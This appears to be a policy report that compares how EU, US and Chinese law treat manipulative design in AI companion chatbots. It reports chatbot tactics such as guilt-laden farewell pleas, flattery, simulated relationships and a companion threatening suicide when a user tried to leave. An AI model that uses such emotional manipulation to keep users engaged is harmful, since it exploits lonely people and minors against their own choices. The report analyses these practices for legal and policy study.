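In autumn 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed two more laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. Before either can become law, the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on its text, and they may change it a great deal.

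One of the farewell hooks from the companion-app audit, "Please don't leave, I need you!", is a useful test of what each law covers.

### The AI Act's two bans

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit certain vulnerabilities. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies).

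To enforce the ban on manipulative techniques, a regulator has to show three things.

| Element | What the regulator must show | "Please don't leave, I need you!" |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met, since the line appeals to guilt by claiming a need |
| Distorted behaviour | The technique aims to impair, or does impair, people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Doubtful |
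| Significant harm | The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | Probably not met by a single farewell |

According to the Commission's guidelines on the bans, published in February 2025, a system that learns manipulative techniques in training can fall under the ban even if nobody intended it to learn them. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a court might still decide that the word "purposefully" excludes such a system.

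The second element is harder to establish. In the farewell experiments, lines of this kind kept people in the conversation only briefly, and many stayed just to say goodbye again. A company could argue that these people understood what was happening and were just being polite.

The harm requirement is the biggest obstacle, because a slightly longer chat is not a significant harm. The Act's preamble does allow for harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could bring a case about a user whom a companion had kept up every night for months. The regulator would then need evidence that the hooks had harmed the user, or were reasonably likely to, and research on chatbot design has so far found little such evidence. The companion that threatened suicide when a user tried to break up with it would make a stronger case, because serious distress is a predictable result of such a threat.

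The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. It covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. One of the guidelines' examples is a children's game that encourages compulsive play by using AI to create personalised, unpredictable rewards. The ban is much narrower for adults. Under the guidelines, loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can be lonely whatever their social or economic position, but exploiting it could still break the ban on manipulative techniques.

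Apart from these bans, the Act places few requirements on most chatbots. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes their duties as minimal unless they use explicitly manipulative practices, and notes that emotion recognition also remains largely legal. The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, and defines it to cover only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The emotion recognition rules therefore do not apply to a company that infers from typed messages that a user is miserable. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that the Act's drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind.

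### Data protection and the Replika fine

The GDPR regulates psychological profiling rather than what a chatbot says when a user tries to leave. A company needs a legal basis for any profiling, such as the user's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's own. It must also tell people what it does with their data. Article 9 bans the processing of sensitive data, which includes data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions, unless an exception applies. For a companion app, the only realistic exception is usually explicit consent.

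The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. So if Grace, the shift worker, messages a chatbot at 2 a.m. and the company infers from her messages that she is depressed, it is probably handling health data and needs her explicit consent. If it infers that she is low in conscientiousness, it is handling ordinary personal data and could rely on a legitimate interest instead of consent. Grace could still object, and the company would then have to stop if it was using the profile for direct marketing.

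None of this helps much against a generic hook such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", which a chatbot can use on everyone without profiling them.

The best-known European case against a companion app was about data protection. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data because it was worried about children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for its processing, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no effective age check, though it said minors could not use the app. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

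So the Garante fined Luka for how it handled data and for failing to keep children out, not for how Replika talks to users. A company could correct all three failings and still offer a companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay.

### Deceptive interfaces and unfair selling

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to covering manipulative replies to a user's goodbye. It prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Regulators do not have to prove significant harm.

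But Article 25 applies only to online platforms, meaning services that store what users provide and spread it to the public, and it exempts most small companies. A private conversation with a chatbot isn't spread to the public. Character.AI's gallery of user-created characters might make part of that service a platform, but it is unclear whether the ban would then extend to what a character says in a private chat. Article 25 also excludes any practice that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers.

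That directive, from 2005, applies to almost anyone who sells to consumers. It bans misleading and aggressive practices and lists some that are always illegal. Two of these resemble farewell hooks: telling consumers that the trader's livelihood is at risk if they don't buy, and giving them the impression that they can't leave the premises until they have signed a contract. But the drafters were thinking of doorstep sellers and sales presentations, and an AI companion that says "No, you're not going" isn't keeping anyone on its premises or asking them to sign a contract.

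If a practice isn't on the list of banned practices, a regulator has to show that it would probably impair an average consumer's freedom of choice and change their decision. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the digital-rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues that existing consumer law often does prohibit deceptive design, but that such complex assessments have done little to stop it. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement and to companies having more power and information than their users. If they are right, companies will keep finding new versions of the designs that regulators ban.

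### The TikTok case

The DSA has stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services create, including risks to users' mental and physical wellbeing, and take steps to reduce them. In February 2026, the Commission made a preliminary finding under these rules that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system (European Commission, 2026).

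The Commission thought that TikTok had paid too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok might have to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender. TikTok called the Commission's account of its platform "categorically false".

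The finding against TikTok is preliminary, so the company can examine the evidence, reply and offer changes. Only a final decision could bring a fine, of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In May 2026, responding to a Parliament resolution on protecting minors online, the Commission described its DSA investigations as ongoing. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was also looking into addictive design at Snapchat.

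The TikTok case matters because the Commission is challenging how the service works rather than particular videos on it. The same reasoning would apply to a companion app that combines streaks, notifications and a character that objects when users say goodbye. However, these risk rules would apply only if the app counted as a platform under the DSA and had enough European users.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

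The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published as a proposal on 11 November 2026, has two main parts, according to its explanatory memorandum. The first would turn the 2005 directive into a regulation, which would apply directly and replace 27 sets of national rules. The second would add rules on matters that the directive's drafters could not have foreseen, including dark patterns, personalisation and addictive design. The rules would apply to any trader who targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based.

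#### Manipulative interfaces

Article 10 would forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA but would cover every trader with an online interface. A companion app could no longer avoid such rules by arguing that its chats are private.

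The proposal would also make clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Consumer law protects such decisions, so it would cover a user's decision to stay for ten more minutes, even if they never paid for anything.

Together, these two changes would make the guilt-inducing farewell much easier to challenge than it is under the AI Act. A regulator would need to show that the farewell was likely to manipulate people, but not that it seriously harmed anyone. The company's best defence might be that a line of dialogue isn't part of an "interface". That argument seems weak for a product that consists mostly of dialogue, but a court would have to decide.

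An annex lists ten deceptive designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. Stanciuc's examples are false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Domínguez de Olazábal also mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The last could describe a chatbot that pleads more than once with someone who is trying to log off. The Commission could add new patterns to the list without a new law, which would help it keep up with chatbots. However, the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the Parliament and Council, so companies may dispute how far this power extends.

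#### Advertisements and prices

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data as the GDPR defines it. The DSA already has similar rules for online platforms, and the proposal would extend them to other traders. If Grace had told a chatbot about her insomnia, the company could not use that health information to show her an advertisement for a sleep tracker. If it had inferred only that she was lonely, the ban probably would not apply, because loneliness is not in itself a sensitive category.

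The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, but Article 12 does not contain one.

Article 13 would bar a trader from using profiling to set personalised prices in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article would oblige a trader to collect more data to find out. This protects privacy, but a pricing algorithm could still learn to charge more to people who write at length late at night. If nobody at the company had labelled those people vulnerable, the company could say that it did not know.

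#### Games and tokens

The proposal is strictest about games:

- Paid loot boxes would be illegal for under-18s. Adults would have to be told the odds and could switch the boxes off.
- Games could not let minors pay to win or to progress.
- Traders would have to show what items priced in a virtual currency cost in real money.
- In products aimed at minors, or that the trader knows minors use, virtual currencies would be off by default for them until a parent approved.

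The rules on virtual currencies could also affect chatbots. A companion app such as Talkie, which sells tokens, might have to show that a character's picture costs €1.80 and not just 200 tokens (the prices are invented).

#### The off switch

Article 17 covers addictive design. According to Stanciuc, it would require services to let users disable features that the company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that the article mentions autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions.

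Journalists who saw a draft shortly before publication described the AI interactions more fully. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese summary of several of their articles, describes them as AI systems that use simulated personal relationships to prolong interaction. The published article therefore probably refers to companion chatbots, although the draft may have changed after the journalists saw it.

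Switching off a streak is simple, but it is less clear what an app should do when a user switches off a simulated relationship, because training may have built warmth and a tendency to prolong conversations into everything the chatbot writes. The company might have to provide a second version of the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues' British trial used colder and warmer versions of one chatbot, which suggests that this is feasible. But a user who wants a warm companion without the pleas to stay would need finer control than a single switch.

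#### Fines and timing

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements that affect much of the EU. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, each country would have to set a maximum fine of at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. If a companion app earned €200 million worldwide, including €50 million in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €12 million, but the national maximum could be as low as €2 million.

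The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force. In 2025, Goodwin thought the law could enter into force by late 2027. Companies would then have until late 2028 to comply, by which time most of today's chatbots will have been replaced.

### How the KIDS Act would differ

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act ("EU Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") on 17 September 2026. According to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, the Act aims to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. The Digital Fairness Act would let adults turn addictive features off, whereas the KIDS Act would make companies remove or avoid many of these features for minors.

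Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh sets out its main requirements:

- Companies must avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, a chatbot may not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- Companies must assess the risks before launch and keep monitoring them afterwards, although the smallest companies do not have to do the later monitoring.
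- Social networks, video platforms and games may not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically or display it prominently to minors.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, as Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports.

The KIDS Act would also set age limits for social media. Children under 13 could not have accounts, those aged 13 and 14 could have limited ones through a parent's account, and older teenagers could have full ones. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, adds that the proposal would ban infinite scrolling, reward tricks and push notifications during sleeping hours for minors on very large platforms. These platforms would have to show that their services are safe, whereas at present the Commission has to prove that a design such as TikTok's breaks the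 rules. They would also have to submit new products to an independent auditor. The Commission would aim to finish investigations within 90 days, and fines could again reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

In November 2025 the Parliament had called for a higher minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agreed, according to the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. That resolution was not binding, but the Parliament could press for the same limit when it negotiates the KIDS Act.

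#### Should a chatbot forget what a child told it?

The limit on memory is the most direct attempt in either proposal to change how chatbots form relationships. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises to always be there. Each message is harmless alone, but months of them could teach the child to rely on the companion instead of people. A chatbot that forgets each conversation would be less able to give the impression that it had missed the child.

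Forgetting also has risks. If a teenager mentions suicide one evening, a chatbot that remembers can check on them the next day. The safety exception would allow this, but the company would have to decide which memories it needs to keep for safety. A broad reading of the exception could let the company keep almost everything, since any sad remark might matter later, but under a narrow reading the chatbot could miss a child who only hints that something is wrong.

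It is unclear how much the limit on memory would achieve. Nobody has shown that memory is the main cause of dependence, and in Google DeepMind's five-day trial, adults felt no closer to a chatbot with memory than to one without. A rule for children may still be sensible as a precaution, and it would protect their privacy whether or not it reduced dependence.

### Is "addictive design" a fair description?

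*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that would create legal duties. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, thinks the term should not be there. In an ITIF statement (2026), Patrick Grady, who leads its European technology work, calls addictive design a "made-up category". He argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement. He adds that if a feature is addictive whenever it leads to "excessive" use, many books and television programmes are addictive too.

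Grady is right that the word "addictive" goes beyond the evidence, and nobody has established a clinical addiction to chatbots either. Games are a partial exception, because the World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder. But the case for an off switch doesn't depend on a diagnosis. A pre-ticked box is an unfair practice even though it causes no illness. In the American experiment on phone use, most people chose to limit their own time on apps, which is a good reason to offer people a switch.

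His objection to "excessive" is harder to answer. A company that tests a new feature can easily foresee that people will use the app more, but it may have no way of knowing when that use becomes excessive. Lawmakers could make the rule clearer by naming specific features, such as streaks and pleas to stay, or by tying it to evidence that users repeatedly try to stop and fail.

### Is an off switch enough?

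Digital-rights groups make nearly the opposite complaint. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that the Digital Fairness Act leaves too much to users, who must each find the settings that turn off features companies design, test and profit from. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, which annoyed people so much that their annoyance became an argument for weakening privacy law. EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) had called for services to be fair by design and by default.

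The Commission did consider having these features off by default for everyone. Its impact assessment rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet in its public consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred a system in which people opt in. (This is weak evidence of what the public wants, since it counts only people who took part and already favoured action.)

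The Commission's reason has some merit. Many people in the phone experiment were content with how much they used their phones, and a default of "off" would inconvenience users like them. But the inconvenience is small, because someone who misses autoplay will notice straight away and can turn it back on, while someone who loses an hour every night may never look for the setting. The Commission also seems to have doubted this kind of setting in the TikTok case, where it criticised tools that depend on users to restrain themselves. The argument for "off" as the default looks stronger, at least for features that serve mainly to prolong use.

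Article 29 of the proposal would address the worry about cookie banners by banning any conduct that undermines the new rules, including interface design. A company could not lawfully hide the switch deep in its menus, for example. How well this works will depend on enforcement.

A related danger is that companies will use the switch as a defence. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some addictive features might already be unlawful under the ban on manipulative interfaces, even if users can turn them off. The proposal does not make this clear. The answer could decide whether a company has to remove the guilt-inducing farewell or can keep it for users who haven't found the setting.

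### Scope and definitions

Legal scholars mostly welcome the Digital Fairness Act but have concerns about its scope. Sibony and colleagues call the title a misnomer because the law would also cover shops and doorstep sellers. They think the Commission should be able to update the whole list of banned practices, not just the digital ones. Domínguez de Olazábal wants a clearer account of how the ban on manipulative interfaces relates to the DSA, because different authorities could enforce overlapping rules against the same design.

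The 2005 directive mentions infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability. The new text would add any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, but Domínguez de Olazábal complains that being vulnerable would be "no longer enough", and points out that loneliness, exhaustion or money trouble can change how a person responds to commercial pressure. The new wording would probably protect a woman who turns to a companion app after a break-up better than the old wording does, but a company could still argue that her distress was not grave enough.

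Dependency is harder to define in the KIDS Act, because a lonely teenager may benefit from some attachment to a chatbot. Roeingh points out that the proposal does not explain where attachment becomes dependency, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A chatbot can also seem like a friend without calling itself one, just by being consistently warm and agreeable. Companies would have to predict before launch which designs are likely to create dependency, although researchers have trouble measuring it even after months of use.

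Article 14 does not expressly mention training. A company could remove the hearts, the pet names and the "I missed you" messages, then train its chatbot on teenagers' approval and produce much the same behaviour. The duty to avoid harmful "system behaviors" might cover this, but a regulator would have to detect the behaviour by testing the finished chatbot. A rule about which signals companies may use in training would address the cause more directly.

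Age checks have also drawn objections. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European Consumer Organisation, told The New York Times that they are not a "silver bullet" and create privacy problems. CCIA Europe, which lobbies for technology companies, warned that collecting ages, identity documents and links between children and parents would attract criminals. The Commission has responded with plans for an age-verification tool that is meant to preserve privacy and is due by the end of 2026. It is hard for the law to treat minors differently without some form of age check, and Replika's case shows that a sentence in a company's terms is not an adequate substitute.

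## How do the United States and China regulate chatbot design?

In the United States, most rules on how chatbots treat their users come from the states. The earliest mainly require companies to disclose certain facts, such as that the user is talking to a machine. Laws from 2026 also limit what a chatbot may do to retain users, though these limits apply almost entirely to under-18s. China's rules took effect in July 2026 and cover adults too.

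### The first two state laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. *Section 1700 Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation and "facilitate ongoing engagement", asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. This is close to a description of engagement optimisation, but the law uses these features only to decide which products it covers and does not restrict any of them. It also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that the law doesn't apply.

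*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, requires covered companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours after that. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

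California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, has a broader definition that covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) contains these main provisions:

- If a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, the company must say that it is not.
- The company must have a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services.
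- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content.
- It must warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- From July 2027, it must report its crisis referrals and protocols to the state every year.
- Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

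Apart from their rules on self-harm and sexual content, both laws only require disclosure. Neither would stop a companion chatbot from telling a user, "Please don't leave, I need you!" Character.AI's users averaged 75 minutes a day, so a typical user would rarely see the three-hour notices.

### The ban that California dropped

An earlier version of SB 243 did limit engagement tactics. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 243*, describes a duty to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

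As amended on 3 July, California's SB 243 still restricted strategies that maximise engagement by manipulating users emotionally. By September, a duty to disclose that the chatbot is artificial had replaced this restriction. Late amendments also replaced outside audits with self-reporting and limited the three-hour reminders to users known to be minors, and the bill lost some support as a result, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243*.

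Industry pressure is the most likely reason for the change, since a coalition including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also opposed it. But the ban also had problems. It could have covered a language tutor that suggests another lesson, since that encourages more use. It was also unclear what would count as a reward, because a chatbot's compliments arrive at unpredictable intervals without anyone scheduling them.

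### Laws that limit design

In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them in certain ways. He objected that its broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using the products altogether. OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, but halted it after other child-safety groups criticised it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

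#### California's Adam's Law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 in September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

From July 2027, companies that let under-18s use companion chatbots must apply default settings that only a parent can change. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets these defaults:

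- no memory of earlier conversations, with somewhat looser rules for those aged 16 and 17
- no push notifications
- no more than one hour in a single session
- no more than two hours a day across all the company's companion chatbots

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, claiming to have emotions, or asking the child to buy things to keep the relationship going. These rules cover most of the tactics in the companion-app audit that chatbots used to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye.

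The law also covers "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The late June version of the bill defined sycophancy as validating users with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement. The final wording should be easier to enforce, because a prosecutor can read a reply but usually cannot see why training produced it.

Another provision limits the use of children's personal information to purposes such as providing the service and keeping users safe. This might prevent a company from training a chatbot on children's thumbs-up ratings, although the company could argue that training is part of maintaining the product.

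Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent default setting that affected 100,000 children could in theory lead to a $500 million penalty. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI would have been exempt because its revenue was far below that threshold, and most companion apps will probably be exempt too.

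SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it presumably takes effect on 1 January 2027, as most new Californian laws do, but the replacement rules start six months later. Unless another law fills the gap, California will not require break reminders for minors in the first half of 2027.

#### New York's twelve banned features

New York's second law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors outright instead of leaving the choice to parents, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The banned features in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) include emotional appeals, flattery, and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. The law covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions for uses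 such as customer service.

A company may offer these features only to users it has verified are adults, and a self-declared age isn't enough. An adult who refuses an age check would therefore also get the restricted chatbot. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

The New York law is stricter than California's, but its wording causes more problems. It bans outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, so a teenager who asks which of her two poems is better might not get a direct answer. It also bars a chatbot from using health or personal information from any earlier session, with no exception for safety. If she mentioned self-harm on Monday, the chatbot could not use that information on Tuesday. California's restriction on memory exempts information needed to keep the child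 safe.

The law refers directly to engagement only once, where it prohibits outputs that optimise engagement in ways that "supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could therefore still optimise for engagement as long as it left the guardrails intact.

#### Other states

In *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), Gluck and Fryc count about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Washington's HB 2225, now law, most closely addresses the behaviour described in the farewell research. It restricts chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to end a conversation. It also requires reminders that the chatbot is not human, every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

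California passed AB 1709, a separate law on social media, alongside SB 1119. Platforms must either stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or bar those users entirely. According to Lecher, the EFF called the bill "well-intentioned, but deeply flawed" and argued that it defined addictive features so broadly that it amounted to a complete ban.

### The federal inquiry and the rival bills

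In September 2025 the FTC, the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from user engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm to children, and use what people tell their chatbots.

The question about engagement is the most useful, because it could reveal internal targets and A/B tests that outsiders never see. But the FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years; the agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

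#### The Addictive Design Act

Becca Balint, a Democrat from Vermont, introduced the Addictive Design Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would ban companies from giving under-18s an AI chatbot with "addictive design features". *Addictive Design Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines these as elements designed to mimic human behaviour, build an emotional relationship or keep the user on the chatbot, and lists six examples.

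| Listed feature | Why it might prolong use | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Typing bubbles | They make the chatbot look like a person composing a reply | They also show that the program is working |
| Avatars | A face may encourage attachment | A maths tutor with a cartoon owl has one too |
| Using personal information from earlier conversations | The chatbot seems to know the user | It also saves the user from repeating things |
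| Requiring more engagement or payment to continue | The user has a reason to stay active or pay | Ordinary limits on free accounts may count |
| Conversations over two hours | Long sessions may be compulsive | A long homework session would count |
| Impersonating a real person | The user may already be attached to that person | A history lesson might do this |

The bill does not make clear whether a listed feature always counts as addictive or only when a company designed it for one of the three purposes. Under the second interpretation, the bill would not cover the owl, but the government would have to prove what the company intended.

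There is also little evidence for the individual features. In Google DeepMind's trial, memory did not make adults feel closer to a chatbot over five days, and none of the experiments described earlier isolated the effect of typing bubbles. The list leaves out the tactics with the best evidence, such as teasing farewells, though the general definition would probably cover them.

The fine for addictive features is only $5,000 per violation, and a related series of events counts as one violation. A press release on Capitol Releases describes the fine as up to $5,000 for each young person affected, which could be far more. The bill would also require companies to give anonymised data to universities with grants under the Act, with a fine of up to $10 million for refusing. Because that maximum is 2,000 times the fine for addictive features, the bill might do more to help research than to change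 chatbot design.

Two of its findings seem written with the First Amendment's protection of free speech in mind. One calls protecting young people a "compelling government interest", and the other says that restricting these features is the "only effective means" of doing so. Courts look for a compelling interest and narrow means when a law restricts speech because of its content. However, they can judge both points for themselves, and "only" is hard to defend while other bills propose milder remedies.

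#### Rival bills

The House sent Balint's bill to two committees, and it has several competitors:

- The CHATBOT Act, from the senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would let parents set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications.
- The People-First Chatbot Act would make developers disable harmful design features for minors and regularly assess whether their products foster emotional dependence, according to Whitford (2026), in *Tailored design, privacy rules drive latest US chatbot bill*, which appears to describe this bill.
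- An August draft in the Senate, the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute as modified again* (2026), also criticises typing bubbles, along with frequent notifications and unprompted messages.

The bills differ mainly on who should act. The CHATBOT Act relies largely on parents, while Balint's bill and the People-First Chatbot Act would require companies to change the product even if parents do nothing.

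### Engagement as a product defect

Some families have sued chatbot companies without waiting for these laws. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an emotional relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to StateScoop, both suits allege that addictive, reward-based features contributed to the harm.

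The families' lawyers mostly treat the chatbot as a defective product, like a car with bad brakes. A family must show that the design was unreasonably dangerous, or that the company failed to warn of a danger, and that this caused the death. It doesn't have to show that the company intended harm. The Raines' complaint cites the chatbot's memory of intimate details, human-like empathy, flattery, push for further replies, and constant availability. They later added a claim that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards on suicide to increase engagement.

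#### Is a reply a feature or speech?

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words, as it has protected songs and games that families blamed for suicides. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway declined to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not over the ideas expressed in the conversations.

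That distinction is fairly easy to apply to a social network, where infinite scroll is separate from the posts. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot. "Please don't leave, I need you!" expresses something, but it also works like autoplay, because it keeps the session going after the user has decided to stop. A court could treat a character's script as speech and the company's choice to reward longer sessions in training as design. A family would need internal records to prove that choice.

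Conway's ruling does not settle the question for other courts. Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over minors in January 2026, including Garcia's, so hers will not produce an appeal ruling. (The source for the settlements, AlgeriaTech, is a minor outlet, but the settlements themselves were widely reported.)

#### Causation

The other main defence is that the chatbot did not cause the death. OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk before he began using it. The Raines' case depends on what ChatGPT said at other times, and on whether its design made him more likely to keep confiding in it than to talk to his family.

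Research on chatbots in general cannot establish whether a design harmed a particular person. The four-week trials found little or no average harm, but a product could seriously harm one user in 100,000 without noticeably changing the average. In a civil case, jurors use the person's records and expert testimony to decide whether the design was more likely than not a substantial cause of the harm.

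#### The social media verdicts

A jury has accepted this kind of argument about social media. In March 2026, at the end of the Los Angeles trial in which Zuckerberg testified, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded a young woman $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Her lawyers had focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than particular posts. The companies disputed the verdict.

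In the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer-protection law. That case was mainly about child exploitation and misleading safety claims, so it is less relevant to engagement.

Neither verdict binds another court, and chatbot cases differ from social network cases in ways that help each side. Social networks can invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects them from liability for what other people post. A chatbot company generates the replies itself, so the law may not protect it. But a family suing over a chatbot has to rely much more on the words it produced, which makes the free-speech defence stronger.

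### China's rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services apply nationwide. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued them on 10 April 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). They took effect on 15 July.

China's Interim Measures cover services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication to offer emotional care, companionship or support. They exempt work assistants, among other services, as IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* explains. Article 10 sets requirements for how companies design covered services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026).

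A draft from December 2025 spells out the approach in more detail, though the final wording may differ. Companies were to have safeguards for mental health and warnings about dependence. They were not to make replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing addiction a goal of the design. The draft also included these rules:

- **Dependence:** companies assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, and step in if they find extreme emotions or addiction.
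- **Reminders:** they tell users that they are talking to AI, and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.
- **Exit:** they offer an easy way to leave an emotional companion and do not use design to trap people.
- **Minors:** they provide a special mode with time limits, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship.
- **Conversations:** they let users delete their chats, and get separate consent before using chats to train models.

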